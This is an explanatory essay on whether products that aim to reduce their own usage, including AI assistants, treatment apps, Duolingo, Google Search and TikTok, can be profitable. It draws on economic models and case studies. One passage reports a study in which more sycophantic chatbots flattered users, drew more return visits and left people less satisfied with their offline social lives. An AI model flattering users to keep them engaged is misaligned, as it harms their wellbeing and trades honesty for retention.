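# Can a product succeed commercially if it aims to reduce its own usage?

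## What does it mean for a product to aim at reducing its own usage?

A product aims at reducing its own usage when its makers consider it a success if customers come to use it less or stop using it. The idea is older than software. Nicotine patches come in decreasing doses, so that after a couple of months the smoker should need neither cigarettes nor patches, and driving schools teach pupils to drive without them. Today the question comes up mostly about apps and online services, including treatment programmes for depression, dating services, tutoring software, tools that block distracting websites, and AI assistants like ChatGPT and Claude. Software intensifies the conflict between helping customers and keeping them, because a company can record every visit and change the product within days to increase visits.

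### Three different aims

A product can aim to reduce its own usage in three ways, which people often confuse. The first is to end the need for the product, as when a patient recovers and deletes a treatment app, or two people meet through a dating service and both cancel. The second is to do the same job in less time. A search page that shows the answer at a glance lets the user leave sooner, probably to return tomorrow with a different question. The third is to curb excessive use while both the company and the customer expect their relationship to last. A video company that lets parents cap viewing at an hour a day still wants the family to keep subscribing.

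A single AI assistant can pursue all of these. Suppose a student has an essay due every Friday. If the assistant coaches her in outlining and revising until she can write alone, she eventually stops using it for essays. Her use rises first, though, because coaching takes dozens of messages, while writing the essay for her takes one. When she wants to dispute a phone bill, the assistant drafts the letter in a single reply. This saves her time without teaching her anything, which is fine with her. Late one night, after she has been chatting for two hours, the assistant suggests a break. This shortens only that session, and she remains a customer.

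Suppose the assistant writes her essay for her, as it handled the phone bill. She gets the essay in one message and uses the product very little that day, but she will need it again every Friday after that. Saving her time works against ending her need for the product. *Flourishing Considerations for AI* (VanderWeele and Teubner, 2026) points out that much depends on how a company packages the technology. Nearly the same algorithms could power a tool for statistical analysis and a chatbot built to solve homework, but the paper considers the homework chatbot likely to impede learning.

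Companies also conflate these aims. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) combines helping people learn, helping them finish tasks quickly (it says less time in the product is often a good sign) and reminding them to take breaks during long sessions. It also says the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

### Staying and leaving

*Usage* is how much a person uses a product, and the unit matters. For a gym, it could be visits or hours. For an AI assistant, it could be time, messages, or computation, and a long research task may use a lot of computation but little of the user's time. *Engagement* refers to the usage measures that companies track and try to raise, such as daily users and session length. *Retention* is the share of customers who are still using or paying for a product after a given time. If 100 people join a gym in January and 40 are still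 members in December, the gym has retained 40%, even if half of those 40 have not visited since spring.

These measures do not distinguish between customers' reasons for leaving. In a *successful exit*, the customer no longer needs the product, as when a learner passes the driving test. A customer who leaves while the need remains is *giving up*, as when a learner fails the test three times and takes the bus. Both appear in the company's records as inactive accounts.

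Web search shows how far usage records can mislead. Search engineers call a search "abandoned" when the user clicks on nothing, and call this "good abandonment" when the results page itself supplied the answer. For *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Microsoft staff, trained judges reviewed whole search sessions, with video recordings, and decided whether each search had succeeded. They judged 1,008 of 1,895 abandoned searches (53.2%) successful and 325 of 5,009 searches that led to a click (6.5%) unsuccessful. The sample deliberately overrepresented difficult sessions, so these percentages do not describe search in general, and the judges inferred success from behaviour instead of asking users. On this sample, an older automatic rule for telling good abandonment from bad was right only 45% of the time. The new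 model, which takes account of scrolling, time on the page and whether the user rephrased the question, was right 68% of the time. It still misclassified about a third of the abandoned searches, even though a search lasts only minutes and leaves a detailed record.

With treatment, it is harder to tell from usage data whether people left because the product helped them, and the stakes are higher. Eysenbach (2005), in *The Law of Attrition*, pointed out that few people finish online health programmes. Of the 19,607 people who used MoodGYM, a programme for depression, on the open web, 97 completed all five modules, compared with 41 of 182 (22.5%) in a trial. Christensen and Mackinnon (2006), in *The Law of Attrition Revisited*, replied that some of the dropouts may be "e-attainers", people who got what they came for. They wrote that many young people do not recognise feeling lousy as depression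 or anxiety. A brief visit gives them a name for it, and one module may be all they wanted.

The reply is plausible and shows that low completion does not establish failure, though it does not establish success either. Christensen and Mackinnon gave no estimate of how many of the 19,510 who stopped early were attainers, and they could not have derived one from usage data. The ambiguity also lets a company that is losing bored customers claim that they left because they had met their goals.

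### What counts as better off

Some dependence is harmless. Most people who wear glasses depend on them completely and have no wish to stop. *Endorsed reliance* is dependence that the user would approve of on reflection. The idea appears in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* gives the example of someone who asks for code and may have no interest in learning to write it. The situation changes if the person has expressed a wish to improve. A driver who follows satellite navigation through a strange city endorses the reliance, but a trainee taxi driver trying to learn the streets would not. The same use of a product can therefore be right for one customer and wrong for another, depending on what each wants from it.

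*User flourishing*, as it is often called in this debate, is a wider standard than endorsement. VanderWeele and Teubner define flourishing as the degree to which all aspects of a person's life are good, including the person's surroundings. They group it under six headings: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. A product helps its users flourish if their lives go better for having used it. This standard is much broader than satisfaction with the product, since a user can be delighted with an app that makes her lose sleep and friends.

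People disagree about what makes a life go well, and therefore about whether a particular product is good for its users. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper with authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, sorts theories of a good life into four families. In hedonic theories, what matters is pleasure and the absence of suffering. In conative theories, it is getting what one wants, including what one wants on reflection. In objective list theories, some things, such as understanding or close relationships, are good for people whether or not they desire them. In perfectionist theories, what matters is developing human capacities such as self-mastery and practical wisdom. The student with the instant essay is relieved and got what she asked for, so she would score high on a simple hedonic or conative measure. She would score lower on the other two because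 she has understood little and exercised no skill. She would also score lower on a conative measure that considered what she wanted from her education.

Laukkonen and colleagues do not choose among the families, and they warn that a system built around someone else's idea of the good life becomes paternalistic. They argue that users should authorise the guidance. One person may want an assistant that simply follows instructions, while another asks to be held to a long-term goal. This makes the user's consent central to any attempt to reduce use. An app that locks itself at midnight has that consent if its owner set it to do so, but not if it locks because the developer thinks people should be asleep.

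Flourishing is harder to measure than clicks, which software records as they happen. It shows over months, mostly away from the product, and depends on everything else in a person's life. Laukkonen and colleagues want to know whether an assistant acts as a scaffold for growth or as a crutch that creates dependence. To find out, researchers have to follow the same people over time, which is difficult on a large scale. They also need a comparison with life without the product, which is often missing. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) found relatively little research that estimates the effect of chatbot use on mental health or flourishing. One randomised trial it discusses compared ways of interacting with a chatbot, such as text and voice, but had no group that went without one. Questionnaires on flourishing exist, but the daily data a company has is usually a count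 of visits.

### Who pays, and what investors see

The *payer* is whoever pays for the product, and this need not be the person who uses it. A school buys the mathematics app that its pupils use, and an insurer may pay for a patient's treatment programme. Most of the products at issue earn their money in one of four ways, or in some mixture of them:

- Under *advertising*, advertisers pay to show messages to users, so the company sells its users' attention.
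- Under a *flat subscription*, the customer pays a fixed fee for each month or year, whatever the usage.
- Under *metered billing*, the charge rises with usage, as on an electricity bill or when a software firm pays for an AI model by the amount of text it processes.
- Under *outcome-based payment*, some or all of the money depends on a measured result, as when an employer pays for a stop-smoking programme only for the staff who quit.

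Whichever of these a company relies on, outsiders tend to judge its prospects by growth in use. Duolingo is a good example because its best-known product, a language-learning app, is supposed to teach people a skill. The headline of its results for the third quarter of 2025 led with daily users, who had passed 50 million (Duolingo, 2025). A year later the number was 64.9 million, up 29%, and the company had set aside $11.4 million for a company-wide bonus tied to a daily-user target, according to *Duolingo Q3 2026* (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

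A company's target shapes its product. Duolingo runs hundreds of A/B tests a week, giving different versions of the app to different groups of users. Its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, says these tests have mainly improved retention, according to *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Sanders, 2026). In partnerships with two video games, players earned rewards only by returning to Duolingo over several days, which helped to establish a habit. Von Ahn describes the year's plan as teaching better and gaining users. For a beginner, the two may go together for years, since few people learn a language without regular practice. But daily-user figures would be just as high if learners kept the habit and stopped learning, and a learner who became fluent and deleted the app would count against the bonus.

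Retention figures alone can't show whether a product that aims to reduce its own usage is working. If two treatment apps each lose 80% of their users within three months, one because the users recovered and the other because they found it useless, an investor who sees only the retention curves can't tell the apps apart, and both look like shrinking businesses.

Investors, however, value use as a sign of future revenue rather than for its own sake. Duolingo's daily-user growth slowed through 2025, and Sriram and Rooprai reported that investors were scrutinising the slowdown. The company then chose to put user growth ahead of near-term income. It expected its bookings (sales to customers, including subscriptions paid in advance) to grow about 11% in 2026, when its earlier approach might have delivered roughly 20%. Despite the focus on user growth, the shares fell 14% after the first-quarter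 results, The Next Web reported, even though the company had beaten every forecast for the quarter. Duolingo's managers had themselves linked use to revenue in November, when they said that users can take years to start bringing in revenue. A product that people are meant to stop using lacks this sign of future revenue, so its maker has to persuade investors with other evidence.

### The case in favour of use

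Heavy use can be a good sign. People return to much software because it is good, just as they return to a good baker. The search study by Hwang and colleagues gives this some support. In 12 experiments that had significantly changed the number of search sessions per user, estimated search success moved in the same direction as sessions in seven, in the opposite direction in one, and not clearly either way in four. Six of the seven experiments where the two measures agreed had changed the ranking or presentation of results. Among the five experiments of other kinds, they agreed in only one. On this small sample, return visits are a fair guide to value when a company has changed the quality of the answers, but a poor one when it has changed something else, such as the interface or the way it makes money.

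Reduced usage isn't good in itself, since slow servers, wrong answers and high prices also reduce it. A man with high blood pressure who deletes his medication reminder app lowers his screen time but raises his risk of a stroke. Askell and colleagues argue that an unhelpful assistant is never automatically safe, and that failing to help usually has downsides. They want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion.

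People can return to a product because they find it valuable or because they feel compelled to, and counting return visits doesn't distinguish the two. Ruan and colleagues describe an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues that assigned people for three weeks to chatbots that were more or less sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree). Those with the more sycophantic chatbots ended up less satisfied with their in-person social lives but more likely to return to the chatbot, so a company that measured only return visits would have chosen the more sycophantic chatbot.

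The sensible aim is narrower than "less use" and depends on the activity. VanderWeele and Teubner put uses of AI into three groups: those that are good or at least neutral, such as planning a journey; those that are likely to harm, where they place chatbots designed as companions; and those that help up to a threshold and then become counterproductive, such as software that helps autistic children practise social interaction, which succeeds only if the children go on to talk to people. Travellers gain nothing by consulting a timetable less often. With practice software, tutoring and some kinds of treatment, the aim is to bring people to the threshold and then let them stop. The threshold differs from person to person, and a user well past it will appear in the company's figures as one of its most engaged.

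## When does a company gain by helping a customer leave?

A customer who recovers or learns to drive stops paying. How much this costs the company depends on how long the customer would otherwise have stayed and how much the company earns from the customer's success. A short formula expresses this trade-off exactly. The amounts used with it here are hypothetical.

### The value of one customer

*Customer lifetime value* is the profit a company expects from one customer over the whole relationship, discounted to today. For a treatment app with a monthly fee, let m be the monthly margin, the fee minus the cost of serving the customer. Each month the customer has a chance s of a successful exit and a chance f of giving up. When a customer succeeds, the company gains a further amount B, which might be a fee for the result, profit from friends the customer refers, or savings on marketing. The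 company discounts future money at a monthly rate r.

Suppose the company collects at the end of each month. A customer at the start of a month will bring in m, and also B with probability s. With probability 1 − s − f the customer will still be there next month and be worth V all over again. Since all of this is a month away, the company divides it by 1 + r:

V = (m + sB + (1 − s − f)V) / (1 + r)

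Solving for V gives:

V = (m + sB) / (r + s + f)

Helping customers succeed raises V only if the company earns more from a success, B, than from a customer who never succeeds, m/(r + f). This is because V is a weighted average of B and m/(r + f), with weights s and r + f, so raising s moves V closer to B. The derivative of V with respect to s, (B(r + f) − m)/(r + s + f)², is positive under the same condition.

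Suppose the margin is $10 a month, the customer has a 10% chance of giving up each month, and the monthly discount rate is 1%. The threshold is then 10/0.11, or about $91. Now suppose the company improves the treatment, raising the monthly chance of success from 2% to 8%.

| Earned at each success (B) | Customer value when s = 2% | Customer value when s = 8% |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $77 | $53 |
| $60 | $86 | $78 |
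| $91 | $91 | $91 |
| $120 | $95 | $103 |

The better treatment is a large improvement for patients. Four in nine eventually succeed, compared with one in six on the weaker treatment, and the average stay falls from a little over eight months to about five and a half. But if the company earns nothing from a success, it makes about $24 less per customer with the better treatment. If winning a customer costs $60 in advertising, the company makes $17 per customer with the weaker treatment and loses $7 with the better one.

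A team that tests two versions of the app and keeps whichever earns more per customer would discard the better treatment, even though nobody at the company need wish patients ill. It might do so even if B were really $120, because recommendations from recovered patients can arrive months after the test ends.

The threshold depends heavily on f. If 3% of customers gave up each month, a success would have to earn the company $250 to be worth having. If 30% did, $32 would be enough. So the company with the most to lose from a cure is one whose customers would stay for years without getting better. Competition lowers the threshold, because once a rival offers something effective, customers who are making no progress switch to it, which raises f.

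A company can also accept the loss. If it can win customers for $30 each, it makes money whether each customer is worth $53 or $77, and an owner who cares about patients may forgo the difference. Above the threshold, helping customers leave no longer depends on the owner's goodwill.

### What the formula leaves out

The example held f at 10% while s rose, but the two are linked, since people who notice that they are improving are less likely to give up. When B is zero, only the sum of s and f matters, so to break even on the improved treatment, the company would need f to fall by as much as s rises. That means a large drop, from 10% to 4%. If a success also earns $60, which is too little to justify the improvement by itself, f need only fall to about 8.2%, so the two effects together can justify an improvement that neither would justify alone.

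A more effective product should also command a higher price. With B at zero and f back at 10%, a margin of about $14.60 a month instead of $10 would make up for the shorter stays. Over an average stay this comes to $81, against $83 before, so the typical customer would contribute about as much and be far more likely to recover. Patients would presumably pay the higher price if they could tell in advance which app works. Often they can't, and a company can't advertise a success rate if it doesn't know which customers left because they recovered and which left because they got bored.

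Recommendations are the usual hope. What one is worth depends on how else the company could have found the new customer. If advertising would have brought in the same person for $40, the recommendation saves $40, and a successful customer must supply more than two to reach the $91 threshold. If advertising would not have reached that person, the recommendation is worth the whole of V. Suppose each successful customer brings in k such people at once. Then B equals kV, and the formula becomes:

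V = m / (r + f + s(1 − k))

This rises with s only when k is greater than one, meaning that each customer who leaves satisfied must bring in more than one replacement on average. Current users recommend products too, so only the extra recommendations that success produces should count. People talk about some successes more readily than others. Someone who has stopped gambling may tell nobody, but a new driver will happily name the driving school, and couples tell people how they met, which helps a dating app like Hinge, advertised as "designed to be deleted".

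Needs can also recur. Depression often returns, and a person who has learned Spanish may later want to learn Italian. Suppose half of all successful customers come back after two years, each worth as much as the first time. Discounted at 1% a month, the chance that a customer will come back is worth about 39% of V when they leave. This reduces the company's loss when a customer succeeds but can't turn it into a gain, because a single return is never certain and always comes later, which keeps k below one.

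A company can gain by helping a customer leave if it then sells them a different service, and the second sale may be larger than the first. A tutor who gets a pupil through algebra is well placed to sell a year of calculus, because the pupil's progress makes that sale possible. The risk is that the company learns to persuade customers they need more services, whether or not they do.

### How many people still need it

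The formula covers one customer, but a company's total profit also depends on how many customers it can find. Driving schools never run out of customers, because a new group of teenagers reaches driving age every year. Other companies serve a backlog of customers that built up over decades, with few new cases.

If a million people have a curable condition and 20,000 more develop it each year, a company that can treat 200,000 people a year shrinks the backlog by 180,000 annually. After five years, 100,000 people are left. In the sixth year the company treats 120,000 people, the rest of the backlog plus that year's new cases. From then on it has 20,000 customers a year, a tenth of its original number. If the condition is infectious, the decline is steeper because cured people no longer pass it on.

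A company without rivals has a reason to work through a shrinking backlog of patients slowly only if waiting would increase what it earns. If each patient pays the same price whenever they are treated, the company does better to treat them sooner, because money is worth more the earlier it arrives. It then has to plan for the drop in sales by not building factories and hiring staff as though the first five years would last, and by having another product to sell in the seventh year.

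### The hepatitis C cures

The treatment of hepatitis C, a viral liver infection, is a very large-scale test of this reasoning. The American drug company Gilead launched one cure, Sovaldi, in the United States in December 2013 and a second, Harvoni, in October 2014. Gilead's treatments cure more than 90% of patients, as Straube noted in *Is Curing Patients Good for Business?* (2018). Gilead (2015) reported $12.4 billion in sales of the two drugs for 2014. The company's net income rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.1 billion in 2014 and $18.1 billion in 2015, when hepatitis C sales peaked, according to Gilead (2017). In 2018, hepatitis C sales were less than a fifth of their 2015 level.

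Gilead also sells HIV drugs, which patients keep taking because they control the virus without eliminating it. Its accounts therefore allow a comparison between a cure and a continuing treatment.

| Year | Hepatitis C sales ($ billion) | HIV sales ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| 2015 | 19.1 | 11.1 |
| 2016 | 14.8 | 12.9 |
| 2017 | 9.1 | 13.0 |
| 2018 | 3.7 | 14.6 |
| 2025 | 1.3 | 20.8 |

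The HIV figures for 2014 to 2016 include some other antiviral drugs, and the hepatitis C figure for 2025 covers only the later drug Epclusa and its generic version. Gilead (2026) reported that sales of Epclusa and its generic were still falling in the first half of 2026, to $586 million from $687 million a year earlier.

In April 2018 analysts at the investment bank Goldman Sachs treated this decline as a warning in a report on gene therapy, which may cure some inherited diseases with a single treatment. On page 38 they asked, "Is curing patients a sustainable business model?" Profit's *Do cures harm the drug business?* (2018) quotes the passage, in which the analysts acknowledged the great appeal of such cures but worried that they do not bring in recurring revenue as long-term therapies do. Curing hepatitis C also leaves fewer people to pass on the virus, as WHYY's *Are financial incentives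 holding back cures?* explains. The analysts put peak sales, in 2015, at $12.5 billion, which matches Gilead's sales in the United States alone, and expected less than $4 billion for 2018. One solution they suggested was to bring out new cures fast enough to offset falling sales of the old ones, according to Boing Boing's *Goldman Sachs report* (2018).

The forecast was sound, but the sales figures also suggest that a cure can be worth more to a company than a long-term therapy. From 2014 to 2018 the hepatitis C drugs brought in about $59 billion, nearly as much as the roughly $62 billion from HIV drugs. The money also came early, which made it more valuable. At a discount rate of 10% a year, those five years of sales were worth about as much at the outset as $4.7 billion a year for ever, and no drug keeps a protected price for ever. A company choosing in 2013 between this cure and a long-term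 therapy with steady sales of $4 billion a year would have done better with the cure, assuming similar costs.

Goldman's readers were investors, though, and a cure can be an excellent product but a poor basis for a share price that assumes growth. Somebody who bought Gilead shares in 2015 expecting profits of $18 billion every year was going to be disappointed, however much the company had already earned.

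Sales didn't fall only because Gilead was running out of patients. Gilead gave lower net prices as a main reason for the 2018 decline, along with lower volumes caused by increased competition and by fewer patients starting treatment. It didn't separate these effects. Competition would have hurt a long-term therapy too, so the whole drop from $19.1 billion to $3.7 billion can't be attributed to curing people. The backlog of patients certainly mattered, though. Gilead (2015) reported that about 90,000 patients in the United States and the European Union started on Sovaldi or Harvoni in the first quarter of 2015 alone.

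Gilead had no reason to want slow recoveries, because it charged for a course of treatment, typically 12 weeks, and not for each year of illness. If the treatment app's customer instead pays $90 on joining and nothing afterwards, and serving that customer costs $2 a month, the monthly margin m in the formula is minus $2. The threshold is then below zero, so no B is necessary. Raising s from 2% to 8% increases the customer's value from about $75 to $79, because the company stops paying for the service sooner.

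But the company saves the same money when a customer gives up. With s at 2%, doubling the chance of giving up from 10% to 20% would raise the customer's value to about $81, more than the better treatment did. A company paid up front has no financial reason to keep customers, but it also earns the same whether they leave because they recovered or because they gave up. For the hepatitis C drugs, clinical trials and regulators checked that the treatment worked, and doctors could confirm each cure with a blood test. Insurers and governments could pay a high price because they had this evidence. Anxiety apps rarely have evidence of that quality, and their users tend to pay for them themselves, in small amounts. Some health-care payers have instead tried holding back part of the payment until the patient gets better.

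### A comparison with durable goods

Economists have studied a similar problem with durable goods. A manufacturer whose refrigerators run for 30 years sells fewer replacements, but customers pay less for a product that wears out sooner, as Bulow (1986) points out at the start of *An Economic Theory of Planned Obsolescence*. Working from this premise in the early 1970s, the economist Peter Swan showed that even a monopolist would choose the efficient durability, because it profits from supplying any given amount of service as cheaply as possible (Waldman, 2004, *Antitrust Perspectives for Durable-Goods Markets*). The same logic applies to a company that charges up front for a cure.

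Coase (1972) identified a complication in *Durability and Monopoly*. After selling a durable good to the keenest buyers at a high price, a monopolist is tempted to cut the price for everybody else. Buyers foresee the cut and wait, and in the extreme case the price falls at once to the cost of production. Renting avoids the problem, because a company that still owns the goods bears the loss when extra production makes them less valuable. Bulow added that a monopolist who has to sell can reduce the problem by making goods that wear out. In his numerical example, making a unit last longer adds nothing to its cost. A monopolist who rents makes every unit last for both periods and earns 4,050, while one who sells makes units of which only half survive into the second period and earns 3,725.

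It is unclear how often this happens. Waldman thinks Coase's problem is uncommon in practice, because sellers can make contracts about future prices or build a reputation for not cutting them. McAfee and Wiseman (2008), in *Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture*, found that even a vanishingly small cost of production capacity overturns Coase's extreme result. The price of hepatitis C drugs did fall, but Gilead attributed this to competition, and Coase was writing about a seller with no competitors.

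The comparison with cures does not hold for renting. A company that rents out refrigerators wants them to last, because customers keep needing cold food and pay for as long as the machine works. A patient stops needing treatment after recovering, so a monthly fee for treatment would stop too. The nearest equivalent to renting would be to charge the patient, or an insurer, for each year the patient stays well.

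Competition can reverse a company's incentive to keep customers coming back, both for durable goods and for cures. Bulow found that a company expecting a rival has a reason to make its goods last longer, because customers who own a working machine leave a smaller market for the newcomer. The same holds for a cure. When a competing all-oral treatment for hepatitis C reached the market in December 2014, Gilead warned investors that it might push prices down. Gilead had been selling its own drugs for a year by then, and the patients they had cured no longer needed the competitor's treatment.

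## Can a product paid for by advertising want people to use it less?

A drug company can set the price of a cure to reflect its value, but a company funded by advertising can't charge for helping its users in this way, because users pay nothing and advertisers have no reason to pay more for a user who found what she needed and left. When people visit less often or for less time, the company may lose some of its income from advertisers, or *attention revenue*. How much it loses depends on what the advertisers are buying.

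### Paying for minutes and paying for clicks

Some advertisers pay for every thousand times an ad is shown. Others pay only when somebody clicks on the ad, or only when somebody buys. A video app that shows one ad a minute and charges $6 per thousand would earn 36 cents from a user who watches for an hour and 18 cents from one who stops after half an hour. A search engine might charge a plumber $8 for a click from somebody with a burst pipe. It earns the $8 whether the search took five seconds or five minutes, and it earns nothing from people looking up the capital of Peru.

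Charging by the click makes revenue depend less on how long people use a product, but mainly where they arrive wanting to buy something. Somebody scrolling through friends' photographs isn't looking for a plumber, so the app has to show her many ads before she clicks on one. More time in the app then means more clicks, even if advertisers pay only for clicks. The marketing scholars Proserpio and Wilbur distinguish ads that people seek out, as in business directories and search results, from ads that interrupt something else. They write that interruptive ads shrink the audience, whereas research on search engines has found that showing fewer ads can reduce use.

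A company whose users come to buy something can therefore save them time and still make money, but it would find that harder if they stopped coming.

### Google Search

In a 1998 paper that Proserpio and Wilbur quote, Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wrote that they expected ad-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Google began selling search ads two years later and soon charged for them by the click. Even so, in its published statement of principles, *Ten things we know to be true*, Google said it aimed to have people leave its website as quickly as possible, a goal few media companies would share.

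Google's goal of shortening each search fitted well with advertising. Quick, accurate results bring people back with their next question, and ads on searches for things like hotels, insurance or shoes pay for the rest. Google booked $72.5 billion in advertising revenue in the last quarter of 2024, about three quarters of it from search. This is strong evidence that short visits can make money, but Google was not trying to reduce the number of searches.

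That difference caused a dispute inside the company in 2019. Search revenue was behind plan that February, and managers declared an internal emergency, a "code yellow", and pressed the search team for more queries. The US Justice Department presented emails from the episode at its 2023 antitrust trial against Google. In them, Ben Gomes, then head of search, worried that his team was becoming too concerned with revenue. He thought the number of queries was a poor measure of success because engineers could raise it by making search worse, for instance by turning off spelling correction so that people had to search again. He did not object to growth, but he wanted it to come from results good enough to bring people back.

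In 2020 Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's advertising business, took charge of search. The technology writer Ed Zitron argued in 2024 that Google had let its search results get worse for the sake of growth. Google called this baseless speculation. It said it had made its March 2019 ranking changes to improve results, and that its advertising systems do not influence unpaid results.

The emails prove less than Zitron concluded. They show that advertising targets put pressure on the search team and that its head resisted, but not that Google ever took the steps Gomes described. The trial did produce evidence that Google could have afforded to take them. In his August 2024 ruling that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search, Judge Amit Mehta cited a 2020 study in which the company found that it would not lose search revenue if it made its results significantly worse. When users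 have no better alternative, few stop using a product that gets worse, so whether the company holds back depends largely on people like Gomes.

### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

TikTok shows ads in a feed of videos that people watch for entertainment, so it has much more to lose from shorter visits. It still offers tools for limiting use. Parents can set daily limits of between 40 minutes and two hours. By default, teenagers also see a prompt after using the app for 60 minutes in a day, though they can continue by entering a passcode.

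Internal figures on the prompt became public by accident. In October 2024, 14 state attorneys general sued TikTok, and Kentucky's complaint drew on company documents that the state held under a confidentiality order. MediaPost's *Kentucky AG Leaks TikTok Data About Metrics, Teen Addiction* reports that the state redacted the confidential passages so poorly that anyone could read them by pasting them into a text document. A judge sealed the entire complaint after Kentucky Public Radio published excerpts, according to OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024).

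TikTok had tested the prompt and found that it cut teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a fall of 1.4%. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that, according to the complaint, the company judged the feature by three measures, none of which was screen time. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024) attributes the same words to a TikTok project manager describing the feature's goal. The complaint also alleges that TikTok planned to revisit the design if the prompt reduced teenagers' use by more than 10%.

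TikTok responded that the complaint picked out misleading quotes and took outdated documents out of context. It said it had voluntarily introduced safeguards, including default time limits.

The state's lawyers chose which passages to use, and a plan to revisit a design isn't necessarily a plan to weaken it. But if their account is right, TikTok gave up a minute and a half of viewing in return for some public trust. That trade can make sense for an ad-funded company, because public trust is valuable when it faces regulators in many countries. The 10% threshold suggests that TikTok had an idea of how much viewing it would give up.

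### Why rivals can make a product more addictive

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models what an ad-funded company gives up to hold people's attention. Each platform chooses how addictive to be. A more addictive platform is less worth joining, but once a user has joined, each extra minute there is worth more to her. Endless scrolling and loot boxes, the random prizes in some video games, might have this effect. The user sees how addictive each platform is, decides which to join, and then divides her attention among those. Platforms earn in proportion to the attention they get, so each makes itself as addictive as it can without putting her off joining, as long as this brings in more attention.

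In one of their numerical examples, a user gives a platform attention a, and the platform has addictiveness d. She gets a benefit of 1 − e^(−(a − d)) but gives up 0.5a by not doing something else. Her best choice is a = d + 0.69, which leaves her with a net gain of 0.153 − d/2. If she has plenty of time, a platform with no rivals raises d to 0.31. She then gives it 1 unit of attention, compared with 0.69 if d were 0, and her net gain falls to zero, so she is only just willing to join.

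Solving the example for two different limits on her total attention shows what a rival changes.

| Attention she has available | Addictiveness, one platform | Her gain, one platform | Addictiveness, two platforms | Her gain, two platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0 | 0.153 | 0.09 | 0.107 |
| 1.00 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.072 |

Competition helps her when she has a full unit of attention to spend. Both platforms hold back because either would lose her to the other if it became too unpleasant. With only 0.69 units, she is worse off under competition, even though she has two services to enjoy. A single platform would get all her attention anyway, so it has no reason to make itself worse. Two platforms can each take attention from the other by becoming more addictive, and neither gains once both have done it. Ichihashi and Kim compare this to overfishing a common pond.

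In the model, a cap on usage can also make platforms less addictive, because there is less extra attention to win. Lowering the attention a user can spend from 1.00 to 0.69 therefore raises her gain, whether there is one platform or two. With two platforms, a cap on her total time never removes the problem completely, because they still compete for shares of it. Ichihashi and Kim note that a separate cap for each platform could do so.

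But the cap has to apply to everyone. One person's limit won't change how a company designs its product, so in the model nobody chooses one, although all would benefit if everyone had a limit. TikTok's parental limits and its prompt may help a particular family, but they leave the company's incentives much the same. Companies may also want a common rule, because Ichihashi and Kim find that rivals would all earn more by agreeing to limit addictive features if those features are expensive enough to develop.

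Charging users a fixed price removes the reason to make a platform addictive, because the platform earns nothing from extra minutes and addictiveness makes its service harder to sell. Users can still end up worse off than they would be with free platforms. In an example with the same benefit formula, two platforms, and a user who has one unit of attention and loses nothing by spending it, her gain is 0.56 if the platforms are free and funded by advertising. If they charge, each sets a price of about 0.15, and her gain after paying is 0.48, even though the service is better. The free platforms have to offer her more because she could drop one and spend the time on the other, whose addictiveness makes extra minutes there worth more to her.

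All of this assumes that users understand how tempting the service will be and can refuse to join. Ichihashi and Kim say the model fits people who recognise their own weakness for such services and may stay away from them. People who don't anticipate that weakness would probably do worse under advertising than these numbers indicate, because platforms would have less reason to limit how tempting they make their services.

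### Would users be better off paying?

*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) concludes that users are worse off when a platform relies on ads than when it charges a subscription. The argument is purely theoretical. Everyone who joins the platform in the model spends the same fixed time there, so the harm comes from what people buy, not from overuse.

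An ad in this model gives viewers some idea of whether a product suits them, but it can also make an unsuitable product look good. Sophisticated users allow for this, while naive users don't do so enough. In the example that Acemoglu and colleagues plot, the product suits half of all users. The ad leaves a good impression on 70% of the people it suits and 30% of those it doesn't. After a good impression, a sophisticated viewer puts the chance that the product suits her at 70%. A naive viewer, who in this example thinks that ads never make unsuitable products look good, is certain that it does. After a bad impression, the sophisticated viewer's estimate is 30% and the naive viewer's is 23%. Averaged over everyone who sees the ad, the sophisticated estimate stays at 50%, while the naive one rises to 62%.

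Advertising therefore increases demand only among naive users, and the seller raises the product's price in response. Sophisticated users pay the higher price too, even if they never open the platform. When ads mislead often enough, the platform makes more money from advertising than from subscriptions, and both groups end up worse off than if the platform didn't exist. Under a subscription, they would be as well off as without the platform, because a monopoly platform charges exactly what its entertainment is worth to them. Competition between platforms helps only partly, because naive users overestimate how much they learn from the ads.

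*Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026), a University of Warwick working paper, reaches the opposite conclusion. In the study, 1,810 American Facebook users installed a desktop browser extension that observed them for six weeks and then changed the ads for some of them. It hid most ads from 413 people, who were compared with a control group of 414. For another 538 people, it replaced the ads Facebook had chosen for them with ads chosen for other users, and their control group had 445 people.

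Ads made up about 13% of the posts and comments people saw. Hiding them cut that share by 82%, but time on Facebook rose by only about 6%, or 40 seconds a day, an increase too small to distinguish from chance in the main analysis. The response stayed small over 19 weeks. Badly targeted ads had a clearer but slower effect, reducing time on the site by 13% over the 19 weeks. Neither change affected how much people wanted to be paid to give up Facebook for four weeks.

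Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues then simulated a Facebook with no ads and a single subscription fee. Its profits were about the same, but consumer surplus (the value users get beyond what they pay) was lower, because many people would leave rather than pay. When the simulated users could choose between ads and a fee, about 17% chose the fee.

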